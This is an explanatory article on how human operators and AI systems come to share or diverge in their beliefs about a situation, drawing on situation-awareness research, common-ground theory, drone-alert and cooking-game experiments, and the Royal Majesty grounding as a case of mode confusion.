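# Shared beliefs between people and AI systems about a situation, and why users miss an AI's misreading of a chart

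## What does it mean to share a belief with an AI system?

A person and an AI system share a belief about a situation, in a loose sense, when what the person takes to be true matches what the system reports. The question comes up wherever people and software work from the same instruments, images or charts, including in control rooms, cockpits, hospitals and offices. Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It uses the concept of situation awareness, which researchers developed largely around fighter aircraft in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that of common ground, which comes from the study of conversation. Both began as ideas about people, so "share" and "belief" need some care when one party is a machine.

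For example, an operator might have on screen a chart of the pressure at two pumps over one hour and, beside it, a one-line report of the chart from an AI system. The system is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. On the chart, pump A falls from 6.0 to 4.0 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure) while pump B stays at 5.0 bar, so the two lines cross. A correct report would be "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar while pump B held at 5.0 bar." The operator can see everything needed to check the report against the chart.

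### Awareness, belief and mental model

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation (level 1), understanding what they mean (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed this definition in 1988, and *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) applies it to air combat. A pilot sees several aircraft and recognises them as enemy fighters (level 1), classifies their arrangement as a known formation (level 2) and works out how an attack from that formation would probably go (level 3). At level 1, the pump operator sees that A is now at 4.0 bar and B at 5.0. At level 2, the operator understands that A is losing pressure and B isn't, which points to a fault in A itself. At level 3, the operator projects that A will fall to 3.0 bar in another half hour if it keeps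 losing pressure at the same rate.

Level 1 sounds trivial, and it isn't. Endsley and Jones cite a review of US accident reports on commercial airliners in which attention problems in taking in data accounted for 31% of the accidents involving pilot error. Mistakes also travel between levels, as Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, point out: an operator who misses a value will probably misjudge what it means and what follows from it. (Saner and colleagues also mention a rival definition, on which situation awareness is a continuous process of perceiving and acting. For comparing a person with a one-line report, a state of knowledge at a given moment is easier to handle.)

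A situational belief is whatever a person takes to be true of a situation at a given moment, such as "pump A is losing pressure", and it can be true or false. Situation awareness implies that the person is at least partly right. *NLP-Based Approach for Predicting HMI State Sequences Towards Monitoring Operator Situational Awareness* (Singh and Mahmoud, 2020) describes it as the degree to which an operator's state of mind matches the actual state of the process. An operator who is sure that pump A is gaining pressure when it is losing pressure has a situational belief but lacks situation awareness about the pump.

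A person's mental model of the system is their set of beliefs about how it works and where it fails, which are separate from their beliefs about the situation. For example, "This model gets trends right but mixes up similar colours" is a belief about the system, not about the pumps. Beliefs about the situation change by the minute. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes mental models as the more static and general background against which people update their picture of events. Mental models are less static when the system itself keeps learning, and the National Academies committee expects people to find it hard to keep an accurate model of an AI system whose abilities and decisions change.

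Not all authors use the term this way. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, count a team member's view of the current task state as part of that person's mental model, so some of what they study is situational belief. The distinction is still useful because an operator can know which charts the system misreads and still misjudge pump A, or judge pump A correctly without knowing how far to trust the report.

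### Five things that can differ

Between the pumps and the operator's opinion of the report there are several places for things to go wrong. Five items need separate names:

1. The world: the actual pressure in the pumps.
2. The display: the lines, labels and numbers on the chart.
3. The person's situational belief about the pumps.
4. The system's interpretation: the account of the situation that its reports or actions express.
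5. The person's belief about that interpretation: what the operator thinks the system has reported, or is acting on.

The display can differ from the world before anyone reads it. Singh and Mahmoud write that ambiguous indicators in the control room at Three Mile Island in 1979 led operators to override the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 involved more than one mismatch. A single malfunctioning sensor produced data that did not match the world, and flight-control software acted on that data by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The pilots did not know the system could fail this way, which was a gap in their mental model of it.

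The fifth item is the easiest to overlook. In shared autonomy, where a person and a robot jointly control a movement, the robot has to infer which object the person wants. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot observe this inference directly, so they may be wrong about what the robot is trying to help them do. In a study with 25 participants and two assistive tasks, feedback about the inferred goal improved the match between the user's intent and the robot's inference, and users had to correct the robot less. Showing the full set of probabilities behind the inference did not consistently help. So showing people more of a system's internal state does not necessarily help them understand it better.

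A written report puts the system's interpretation into words, but this closes only part of the gap, because readers fill in what a message leaves out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones with a voice assistant. Some alerts named the drone and the problem, while others were just "battery low" and left listeners to work out which drone from what they already knew. Listeners identified the drone almost as reliably as with the full alerts. Their willingness to make such inferences may depend on the source, since the paper cites earlier work in which people read less into a message when told that it came from ChatGPT. The result is encouraging for short alerts, but it also means that the operator's belief about the system's interpretation is partly the operator's own inference. If the pump report reads only "Pressure down 2.0 bar",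 an operator who has been worrying about pump A will assume that it refers to pump A, whichever pump the system had attached that figure to.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Belief alignment is agreement between a person's situational beliefs and the system's interpretation. It does not imply that either is correct. Suppose the question is what pump A did over the hour (it fell):

| Operator's belief | System's report | Do they agree? | Who is right? |
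|---|---|---|---|
| It fell | It fell | Yes | Both |
| It fell | It rose | No | The operator |
| It rose | It fell | No | The system |
| It rose | It rose | Yes | Neither |
| It rose | It held steady | No | Neither |

The table has no row in which the operator and the AI differ and both are right, because they are answering the same question about the same pump. Endsley and Jones set out these possibilities for two members of an aircrew and call the shared error the most dangerous, because nothing alerts the crew to it. When two people disagree, at least one of them has a reason to look again. When they agree on something false, they may keep believing it until an outside event intervenes. In the example given, a fighter crew gets a terrain warning about a mountain that shouldn't be on their path. The first and fourth rows feel the same to the operator, because the operator and the AI agree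 in both.

Researchers disagree about whether agreement on an error counts as shared situation awareness. Debra Jones and Endsley said in 2002 that it does, although the awareness is inaccurate. Saner and colleagues use the term only when the two understandings are both shared and accurate. In their example, a situation consists of seven facts. One person reports seven items, five of them true, and the other reports five, four of them true. Four items appear on both lists, but one of those is false, so a simple count of overlaps would credit the pair with a mistake. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and using separate terms for alignment and accuracy resolves most of it. The scoring problem remains, because any measure based on agreement alone will give people higher scores for adopting a system's errors.

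Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that without a standard of accuracy, an observer can detect that two parties contradict each other but cannot tell a false belief from a true one. The pump example has two standards, the display and the actual pressure. The statement "pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar" matches the display but may not match the actual pressure. If A's sensor is drifting, the operator and the system can both read the chart perfectly and still be wrong about the pump. Checking a report against the chart can reveal an error in the report, but not a faulty sensor.

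### Common ground with a machine

People who work together well have more than matching beliefs, even true ones. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, imagines Ken and Maggy agreeing in the morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there, believe that the other expects to be there too, and believe that they share this understanding. Common ground is the sum of the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share, and they can be wrong about sharing them. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, calls it information that is "presumed to be shared by the parties to a discourse".

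Written out in full, common ground is an infinite series: each person knows something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Clark counts 30 propositions for two people in the first four steps alone, and more than 11,000 for ten people. Nobody checks all of these when meeting a friend. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a more plausible account in 1969, in which common ground rests on a shared basis, a fact that both people have and that indicates to each of them that the other has it too. *Using language* (Clark, 1996) gives the example of Clark and his son on a beach, looking at a conch shell that lies between them. The basis is the whole scene, including each one's awareness of it. Two operators standing in front of the pump chart are in the same position, so neither needs to tell the other that A is falling.

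The beach example depends on Clark's explicit assumption that his son is like him in his awareness of the situation. That assumption is no longer supported when a vision-language model replaces the second operator. The remaining operator may know that the system received the image, but cannot tell from the chart which line the system matched to which label, or whether its output will reflect the slope at all. The National Academies committee expects mismatches between people and AI systems partly because the two draw on different sensors and inputs, but here a mismatch is possible even when both have the same image.

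An AI system can share common ground with a person without having beliefs in the human sense. Engineers already use "belief" in a more limited sense. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot's belief is a probability for each goal the user might have, which the software updates as it observes the user's actions. A system can keep similar estimates of what the user already knows, and the assistant that Das and colleagues tested does so to decide which alerts it can shorten. Such estimates are a working counterpart to "knows that the other knows" and don't imply an inner life. The National Academies similarly explain in a footnote that by an AI system's "self-awareness" they mean only that it tracks its own performance and capabilities, not that it is conscious.

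On the person's side, Clark says that people know an artificial agent is not a real one, but pretend that it is a real agent of a nonstandard type and try to build whatever common ground that pretense allows. He thinks this common ground will be limited, because chatbots have no biography and belong to no professional or cultural community. Those limits may not matter much for reading a pressure chart, but it does matter that the operator has little basis for presuming what the system has picked up.

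People normally repair such uncertainty as they go. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe how partners update their common ground moment by moment. They nod, query a phrase or ask "which one?", and stop once they understand each other well enough for the purpose. This process is called *grounding*. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* describes it as typically "one-sided and fixed" with machines. A one-line report is an extreme case. It arrives complete, and the system gets no signal if the operator misunderstands it or accepts it without looking at the chart.

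The safe way to compare a person and a system is to check the person's belief about the situation against the system's stated interpretation, and both against the chart. This doesn't require deciding whether the system believes anything.

### Misreadings, identification errors and compound errors

The one-line report on the pumps can go wrong in two basic ways, and in both at once.

A misreading is a false statement by the system about what a display shows, such as a wrong value, trend or comparison. Suppose a chart shows pump A's pressure falling from 6.0 to 4.0 bar over an hour and ending below pump B's. "Pump A rose from 4.0 to 6.0 bar" reverses the trend, while "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.5 bar" is a smaller misreading that understates the fall. "Pump A ended the hour above pump B" reverses the comparison.

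An identification error attributes data to the wrong object, line, label or unit, or names the wrong object. "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar" describes a line that is on the chart but attributes it to the wrong pump. "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.0 kilopascals" has the right pump and numbers but the wrong unit, which makes the pressures a hundred times too small.

A compound error combines a misreading and an identification error in the same report. If Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar, "Pump B rose from 4.0 to 6.0 bar" is a compound error, while "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar" is a plain identification error. One way to tell them apart is to correct the label. Changing B to A makes the second sentence true, but the first still has the trend backwards.

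The wording of a report does not always show what caused an error. A system could write "Pump A held at 5.0 bar" because it mistook B's line for A's, or because it read the right line but missed its slope. The operator sees the same false sentence in both cases. The figure of 5.0 makes the mix-up more likely, but that is an inference about the cause.

Whether the operator notices an error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it fails to report, instead of checking other available evidence. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of actual errors that users notice. This rate means little without the share of correct statements that users wrongly reject, because an operator who flags every statement would score 100% on both. Suppose an operator sees 20 reports, 4 of them false, and flags 3 of the false ones and 4 of the 16 true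 ones. The detection rate is 75% and the rate of wrongful rejection is 25%.

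## How do shared beliefs form, and how are they measured?

An operator can notice that a report is false only if they hold a belief that contradicts it. That belief can come from the display, from what someone else says, or from inferring what a message left out. The same three sources can lead a person to share a system's belief, but what happens when the system is wrong depends on the source.

### Reading, being told and filling in

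When an operator and a system both read a display correctly, their beliefs match each other because both match the display. Neither depends on the other, so each can serve as a check. How far a look at the display changes a belief depends on attention. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, use a simple rule for this in software that plans alerts for a person supervising drones:

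new belief in *v* = *a* × (1 if the true value is *v*, otherwise 0) + (1 − *a*) × old belief in *v*

Here *v* is a possible value of a reading and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much attention the person gives the reading. Suppose the pump operator gives a probability of 0.2 that pump A is at 4.0 bar, which is its true pressure. If *a* is 0.5, that probability rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If *a* is 0, it stays at 0.2 however long the number is on the screen. The rule doesn't cover a person who looks at the number and misreads it.

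An operator who is looking elsewhere can still learn the value from a report, but their belief will be only as accurate as the report.

The remaining route is inference, from silence as well as from short messages. Benz and Stevens (2018), in *Game Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*, describe one account: if speakers try to be as relevant as possible, a hearer can conclude that any more relevant statement they left out is false. A report that mentions only pump B's steady pressure would then imply that nothing remarkable happened to pump A. This conclusion is fair if the report comes from a colleague who looked at the whole chart. If it comes from a system that failed to pick up A's line, the operator ends up with a false belief even though every sentence in the report is true.

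### The listener's rule

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a mathematical model of how people choose and interpret messages. Its rule for the listener is

*L*(*p* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *p*) *P*(*p*)

- *u* is the utterance, such as "battery low".
- *p* is what the speaker might be referring to, such as drone 3's battery.
- *P*(*p*) is the prior: how probable the listener thought *p* was before hearing anything.
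- *S*(*u* | *p*) is the probability that a speaker who meant *p* would choose the words *u*.
- *L*(*p* | *u*) is the probability that the listener gives to *p* after hearing *u*.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the listener divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose an assistant says "battery low" to someone who is watching four drones and expects drone 3's battery to fail. The assistant has three ways to report a battery problem: "drone 3, battery low", "battery low", and a beep. If it picks among them at random, *S*(*u* | *p*) is 1/3 when *p* is a battery problem on any drone and 0 otherwise.

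| Possible meaning | Prior | Chance of "battery low" | Product | After the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 3's battery | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.200 | 75% |
| Drone 1's battery | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 12.5% |
| Drone 2's battery | 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.017 | 6.25% |
| Drone 4's battery | 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.017 | 6.25% |
| Any other problem | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The choice between the drones depends entirely on the prior. A listener with no reason to suspect one battery over another would assign 25% to each.

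Listeners can also draw information from a speaker's choice of words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain this with a game in which a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Taken literally, "blue" is equally likely to mean the blue square or the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the simplest version of the model, that speaker says "blue" a third of the time, while a speaker who means the blue square says it half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. A listener who knows this and hears "blue" assigns a 60% probability to the blue square.

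The same thing can happen with the drones. Suppose the listener thinks the assistant omits the drone's number mainly when the listener already expects the problem. Suppose also that this makes the chance of the short alert 0.8 if the problem is drone 3's battery and 0.1 for each of the others. The products are then 0.48, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, which gives drone 3's battery a probability of 96%.

So far the speaker knows the facts, which is the assumption that fails when a system misreads a chart. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) extends the rule to a speaker who cannot fully observe the world. The listener then has to consider each belief *b* that the speaker might hold and how probable that belief is if the true state is *s*. For a finite set of beliefs, the rule becomes

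*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ Σ *S*(*u* | *b*) *P*(*b* | *s*) *P*(*s*), summed over *b*

Suppose pump A fell. The operator has glanced at the chart and is 90% sure of this, but the system reports that A rose. An operator who treats the system as infallible has to conclude that A rose, giving up a correct belief for a false one. An operator who thinks the system gets the direction wrong one time in ten compares 0.9 × 0.1 (A fell and the system misread it) with 0.1 × 0.9 (A rose and the system read it correctly). The two products are equal, so each direction is 50% likely and the operator has good reason to look at the chart again. The operator's mental model of the system enters this calculation through the term *P*(*b* | *s*).

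People differ in how much they reason this way. Mayn found in a doctoral dissertation that reasoning ability and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and feel) predict how well people do in such reference games, but working memory does not.

### DroneWorld

Das and colleagues designed DroneWorld, the drone-monitoring experiment with full and short alerts, to test whether people would do this kind of inference for a machine while the situation kept changing. The 114 participants watched a grid of 24 numbers, six for each of four drones: battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status. The numbers updated every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click any value that crossed a danger threshold. Three or four values crossed one in each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds. No colour or highlighting marked these values, so participants could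 find them only by reading the numbers or understanding a spoken alert.

Each participant worked through 20 scenes. A briefing before each scene named some of the problems to come, about 75% of them in ten scenes and about 30% in the other ten. After the briefing, participants marked every cell of a grid "No", "Maybe" or "Yes" to show whether they expected trouble there, and they filled in the grid again after the scene. The researchers used these belief probes to check that the briefings had worked, and found that participants remembered the shorter briefings in 94% of trials and the longer ones in 88%.

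Fifty-six participants had a baseline assistant that named the problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other 58 had the planner from the 2025 paper, which uses the listener's rule. For each possible sequence of messages, the planner predicts how the user will interpret each message, where their attention will go and what they will then believe. It chooses the sequence after which the user's predicted beliefs give the most probability to the true values of the readings that are in danger.

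In one scene, the briefing covered drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed and drone 4's altitude, but not drone 3's distance. The scene had seven time slots. A full alert took three, a short one two and a beep one. The baseline gave full alerts about drone 1's battery and drone 3's wind speed, which participants already expected, and had time left only for a beep. The planner gave a short alert ("battery"), a full alert about drone 3's distance and another short alert ("altitude").

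Participants caught 85.8% of the problems (3,329 of 3,879) with the planner, compared with 78.5% (3,048 of 3,884) with the baseline. With the planner, they were better at telling real problems from harmless readings, while the difference in their general readiness to click was not statistically significant. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes with short briefings, where they caught 86.0% with the planner and 74.5% with the baseline. With long briefings, the figures were 85.7% and 82.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

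The researchers had predicted the opposite. In 800 simulated trials in the 2025 paper, modelling the user's beliefs helped most when the simulated user already knew a lot. Real participants with long briefings did fairly well even with the baseline, which probably left the planner less room to help.

Much of the gain came from how the planner used its time. It raised 94.1% of the problems that the briefings had left out, while the baseline raised 38.3%. It also alerted participants to 83.2% of the problems that arose late in a scene. The baseline alerted them to none of these because it had always run out of time by then.

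Participants' first click after a short alert was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29.0% that Das and colleagues calculate for a listener who relies on the words alone. That comparison slightly overstates the role of inference, because a participant who heard "battery low" could also check the four battery readings for the low one. But prior belief played a part. Among the cells that an alert could have meant, each step up in the participant's earlier rating of a cell (from "No" to "Maybe", for example) raised the odds that they clicked it first by 58%, after allowing for the number on display. So participants were combining all three routes.

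The inference took some time. Participants needed 620 milliseconds longer to reach the right cell after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one. But short alerts ended more than a second sooner, so participants were still about half a second faster when timed from the start of the alert.

The experiment doesn't show that short alerts caused the gain, because the planner also chose different problems and different moments to speak. The planner also had an unusual advantage, since the briefings gave it access to what each participant had been told. DroneWorld shows that people can fill in what an accurate system leaves out, but it did not test whether they would notice a false alert, because both assistants were always truthful.

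### Acting correctly without an accurate picture

The researchers also predicted that the planner would leave participants with more accurate beliefs after each scene. They measured accuracy by belief error, the squared difference between a stated belief and the truth. If "Yes" counts as 1, "Maybe" as 0.5 and "No" as 0, a participant who marked "Maybe" for a reading that did become critical has an error of 0.25, and one who marked "No" has an error of 1. The average error was 0.020 lower with the planner, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher. The planner may therefore have improved accuracy modestly, made no difference or worsened it slightly.

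So participants caught more problems without reliably gaining a better understanding of what had happened. A click records what a participant believes at that moment, while the grid at the end also depends on memory. One participant, who struggled with the questions after each round, wrote, "I was not committing things to memory." Participants may have formed a correct belief about each problem but not retained it after clicking, or they may never have combined the separate problems into an overall understanding. Das and colleagues can't tell which happened, and they propose asking about the same event twice, once right after the click and once at the end of the scene.

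Whether the gap matters depends on the job. A belief that lasts two seconds is enough for an operator who only has to respond to drone 3's battery in time, but not for one who has to brief the next shift. It may also be too short-lived for checking an AI's written summary of the past hour from memory rather than against the chart, because an operator could have handled every alert correctly and still remember nothing to compare the summary with.

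A weakness of the belief measure is that it averages only over the readings that became critical, so a participant who marked all 24 cells "Yes" would have an error of zero. The researchers checked for indiscriminate clicking, but this score alone wouldn't reveal it.

### Freezing the task to ask questions

The most widely used way to measure what someone believes during a task is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks questions about the current situation and then restarts it. The score is the share of answers that match what was really happening, so it doesn't depend on people knowing how much they have missed. Asking during the task also gives people less time to forget than a questionnaire at the end would.

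Saner and colleagues used SAGAT with 17 trainees in a military exercise about rescuing missing or captured personnel. They stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked seven questions, including how many incidents the trainee knew of, how badly injured the people were and how great the threat was. The coordinator who ran the exercise recorded the correct answers at each stop. Such answers are usually called *ground truth*, although here they were one team's official account of a simulation.

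They argue that a plain percentage gives people too high a score, because it doesn't properly penalise them for believing in things that aren't there. They correct for this by multiplying a person's score by the accuracy of that person's incident count. If there are three incidents and a trainee reports four, the count is off by a third, so its accuracy is two-thirds and a score of 75% on the other questions falls to 50%.

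Comparing two people is harder. Saner and colleagues start from this formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two people's accuracy scores:

similarity = 1 − |(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)|

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a similarity of 1 − 0.2/1.4, or about 0.86. The formula compares two people's accuracy, not their beliefs. Two trainees who each score 0.2 get a similarity of 1 even if they got different things right, the same similarity as two who each score 1.0. If both score 0, the researchers set the similarity to 0. A further correction lowers the result when either person has miscounted the incidents, but it catches only that kind of error.

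A direct count of matching answers avoids this problem but has a worse one, because it can give an operator who misses the system's errors a higher score than one who catches them. Suppose a system makes ten statements about a chart and three are false. An operator who accepts all ten without looking at the chart matches the system on all ten, while an operator who reads the chart and rejects the three false statements matches it on only seven.

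| | Agreement with the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who accepts everything | 100% | 70% |
| Operator who checks the chart | 70% | 100% |

The operator who did no checking ranks higher on agreement. One remedy is to report agreement separately for true and false statements. Both operators agree with the system on all seven true statements, but the one who did no checking also agrees on all three false ones, while the other agrees on none.

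Another remedy is to score accuracy and similarity separately, as Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023) did for fighter pilots in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*. These two scores don't measure timing, however. *From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"* argues that researchers should also measure when team members become aware of something and how long they stay aware of it. If an operator learns of a pressure drop ten minutes after the system detects it, questions asked at minute eleven will still show a perfect match between them.

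### Predicting what a partner believes

DroneWorld's planner could estimate what people knew from the briefings, but a system outside the laboratory would have to infer this from what it can observe. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tested how well software can make such inferences in a cooking game. Thirty participants each made and served soup alongside a simulated robot, with no way to communicate. They could see ingredients and dishes only in a half-circle in front of their character. Every 30 seconds the game paused for two SAGAT questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make.

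Afterwards, the researchers replayed the games and gave the robot different fields of view. The software kept a record of the objects the robot had seen. It then built a second record, of what the participant should know, by keeping only the objects that had been within the participant's view. It used either handwritten rules or the language model GPT-4 to predict the participant's answers from the second record.

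Errors in the robot's own record carried over to its estimate of the participant's beliefs. In one game, a participant put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot's record still showed the participant holding the plate, and so did its estimate of the participant's beliefs, although the participant probably knew the plate was on the counter.

The predictions matched participants' answers about 50 to 75% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, so some matches will have been luck. Surprisingly, narrowing the robot's view did not significantly reduce agreement. GPT-4 did about as well as the handwritten rules. It did better when the robot could see the whole kitchen, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Agreement is the right measure because the aim is to predict people's answers, including their mistakes.

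The software couldn't predict participants' mistakes. Even when the robot saw everything, its predictions matched participants' answers about as often as the correct answers did, so in effect it predicted that participants would be right. Kolb and Feigh attribute the mismatches to perception, comprehension and memory that the rules did not capture. Participants had usually seen the relevant changes but didn't always recall them. Tracking what was in view can identify a person who had no chance to see something, but not one who looked straight at it and got it wrong, which is the case that matters when a chart is in plain view.

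A rough model of the user may still be worth having. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) reports preliminary results from a map-based decision task, comparing an AI that took the user's goals into account with one that pursued only its own. Users of the second AI took about 8 seconds longer and made about five more clicks to look things up, though performance did not differ significantly. The users' own understanding made a larger difference. Performance was about 22% lower when they had an incomplete understanding of both the task and their AI partner.

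## Why do operators' and systems' beliefs drift apart?

An operator and an AI system can agree about pump A at ten o'clock and disagree at five past because the pressure changed and only the system detected it. The operator's belief was true when it formed but is now out of date. Drift can also begin when the system switches to another mode, or when the operator's attention lapses or they misunderstand a report. If the system instead adopts the operator's mistake, their beliefs still match, but both are wrong.

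### Changes that go unreported

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied drift between people, using pairs who depended on each other for information. Twenty pairs played a video game in which both players stood on the same tower and had to find and photograph certain objects. The Spotter had written descriptions of the objects but couldn't see far. The Photographer had powerful binoculars but no descriptions, and learned what to look for only from the Spotter. Each pair played four eight-minute levels of roughly equal difficulty. Language-model software then went through the transcripts, kept a running record of each player's apparent beliefs, goals and commitments, and flagged four kinds of discrepancy:

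| Discrepancy | Meaning | Example with the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One party believes something and the other believes its negation | The operator thinks pump A is losing pressure, and the system reports that it isn't |
| Omission | One party's picture lacks something that the other party has | The system has logged a valve closing, and the operator doesn't know about it |
| False belief | Established facts contradict the belief | The operator thinks pump A is at 5.0 bar when it is at 4.0 |
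| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts the belief | The operator thinks pump A has a worn seal, and nobody has inspected it |

The categories overlap. An unreported change starts as an omission but also produces a false belief if the operator keeps assuming the valve is open.

The software counted 1,447 discrepancies, from 44 for one pair to 176 for another. Omissions were the largest group. False beliefs and unsupported beliefs were rare, appearing in fewer than a fifth of the levels played. There may have been more false beliefs than the software counted, because contradictions were more common, and when two people contradict each other about a fact, at least one is wrong. The likely reason for the gap is that the software could label a belief false only where an authoritative answer existed, and some contradictions may have been about plans. The omission count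 is also partly an inference, because it compares what a player's role implies they should know with what they talked about. A player who knew something but never mentioned it could look the same as one who didn't know it.

Pairs that had more discrepancies in the early levels tended to have more in level 4. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz predicted each pair's total for level 4 by averaging its totals for the first three levels. Across the 20 pairs, predicted and actual totals had a correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.01), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They caution that this may only reflect stable differences between pairs. A pair that averages 20 discrepancies a level will probably have about 20 in the next one, whether or not the early ones cause later ones. A single pair can also depart far from its own average. Pair 6's count was high at first, dropped sharply in level 3 and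 rose again in level 4.

Omissions were the steadiest category, while many pairs had far fewer contradictions by the end. One plausible explanation is that players tend to discover contradictions when they talk and can then settle them, whereas a player who hasn't heard about something has no reason to ask. There is little evidence linking discrepancies to performance, since Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the scores of only two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5.

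*When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 126 participants planned and wrote popular-science material with either a human or an AI teammate. When the AI left out information, trust within the team fell, which hurt communication and performance. Trust falls this way when people notice an omission or at least feel its effects. If nobody notices, trust stays intact even though the operator's understanding of the situation is incomplete.

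### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Sometimes the unreported change is in the system itself. In *mode confusion*, a person believes that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. This happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995. The ship was about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

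The ship had two position receivers, a GPS unit that used satellites and a Loran-C unit that used radio stations on land. When the GPS unit had no satellite data, it switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Wind and current make these estimates less accurate over time. The unit marked the switch with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then continuously displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) on a screen about 3 inches high. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The watch officers all testified that they knew what the symbols meant and had not seen them during their watches.

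The autopilot did not detect the change either. The GPS unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for this (NTSB, 1997). It kept steering by the estimated positions and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea, which pushed the ship west-southwest. The autopilot's manufacturer told investigators that it had learned during the ship's construction that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but not that the GPS would default to dead reckoning, so its engineers held a false belief about the GPS years before the crew did.

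Meanwhile, the displays looked normal. The radar screen showed the planned track on a map overlay, and on the evening of the accident the GPS and radar displays put the ship within 200 metres of that track. Every hour, the officers plotted the ship's GPS position on a paper chart. The displays and the chart agreed because they all used the same position data. The crew's belief about the ship's position matched the displays, but both were wrong.

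There were other clues. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. When the master asked whether he had detected it on radar, he said yes. Neither mentioned a visual sighting. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. Radio towers on Nantucket have flashing red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes are usually too far away to see. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing further. A fishing boat's crew also tried to warn the cruise ship by radio that it was in an unusual place, but their English calls conveyed no urgency, and they discussed the ship's wrong position only in Portuguese.

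The master twice asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy, and both times the second officer said he had, although he hadn't. The second officer later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to reflect the buoy. The master therefore mistook a conclusion drawn from the GPS for an independent sighting, and he gave the reported buoys as one of his reasons for not checking the position himself. The ship grounded at 22:25. The master then had both receivers checked and learned that the GPS position was off by at least 15 miles, while the Loran-C position was accurate.

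The display could have differed from the ship's real position unnoticed for at most about 34 hours, because the navigator compared the two receivers at about 12:30 on 9 June and found them within about a mile of each other. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June, the Loran-C position was only about a mile from the GPS position. If that is right, the ship picked up some 16 miles of error in under four and a half hours, which would have required it to drift sideways at more than 3.5 knots. That seems unlikely in the 8-knot wind recorded in the midday log, so the error probably lasted much closer to 34 hours than to four.

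The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. An accurate position that could have corrected the crew's belief was visible on the bridge throughout.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes two similar failures in aviation. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preoccupied with a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Before the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent, which made it far steeper than they intended. The selection button showed the unit but the display did not, so the number looked correct even though the unit was wrong.

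### Losing track while supervising

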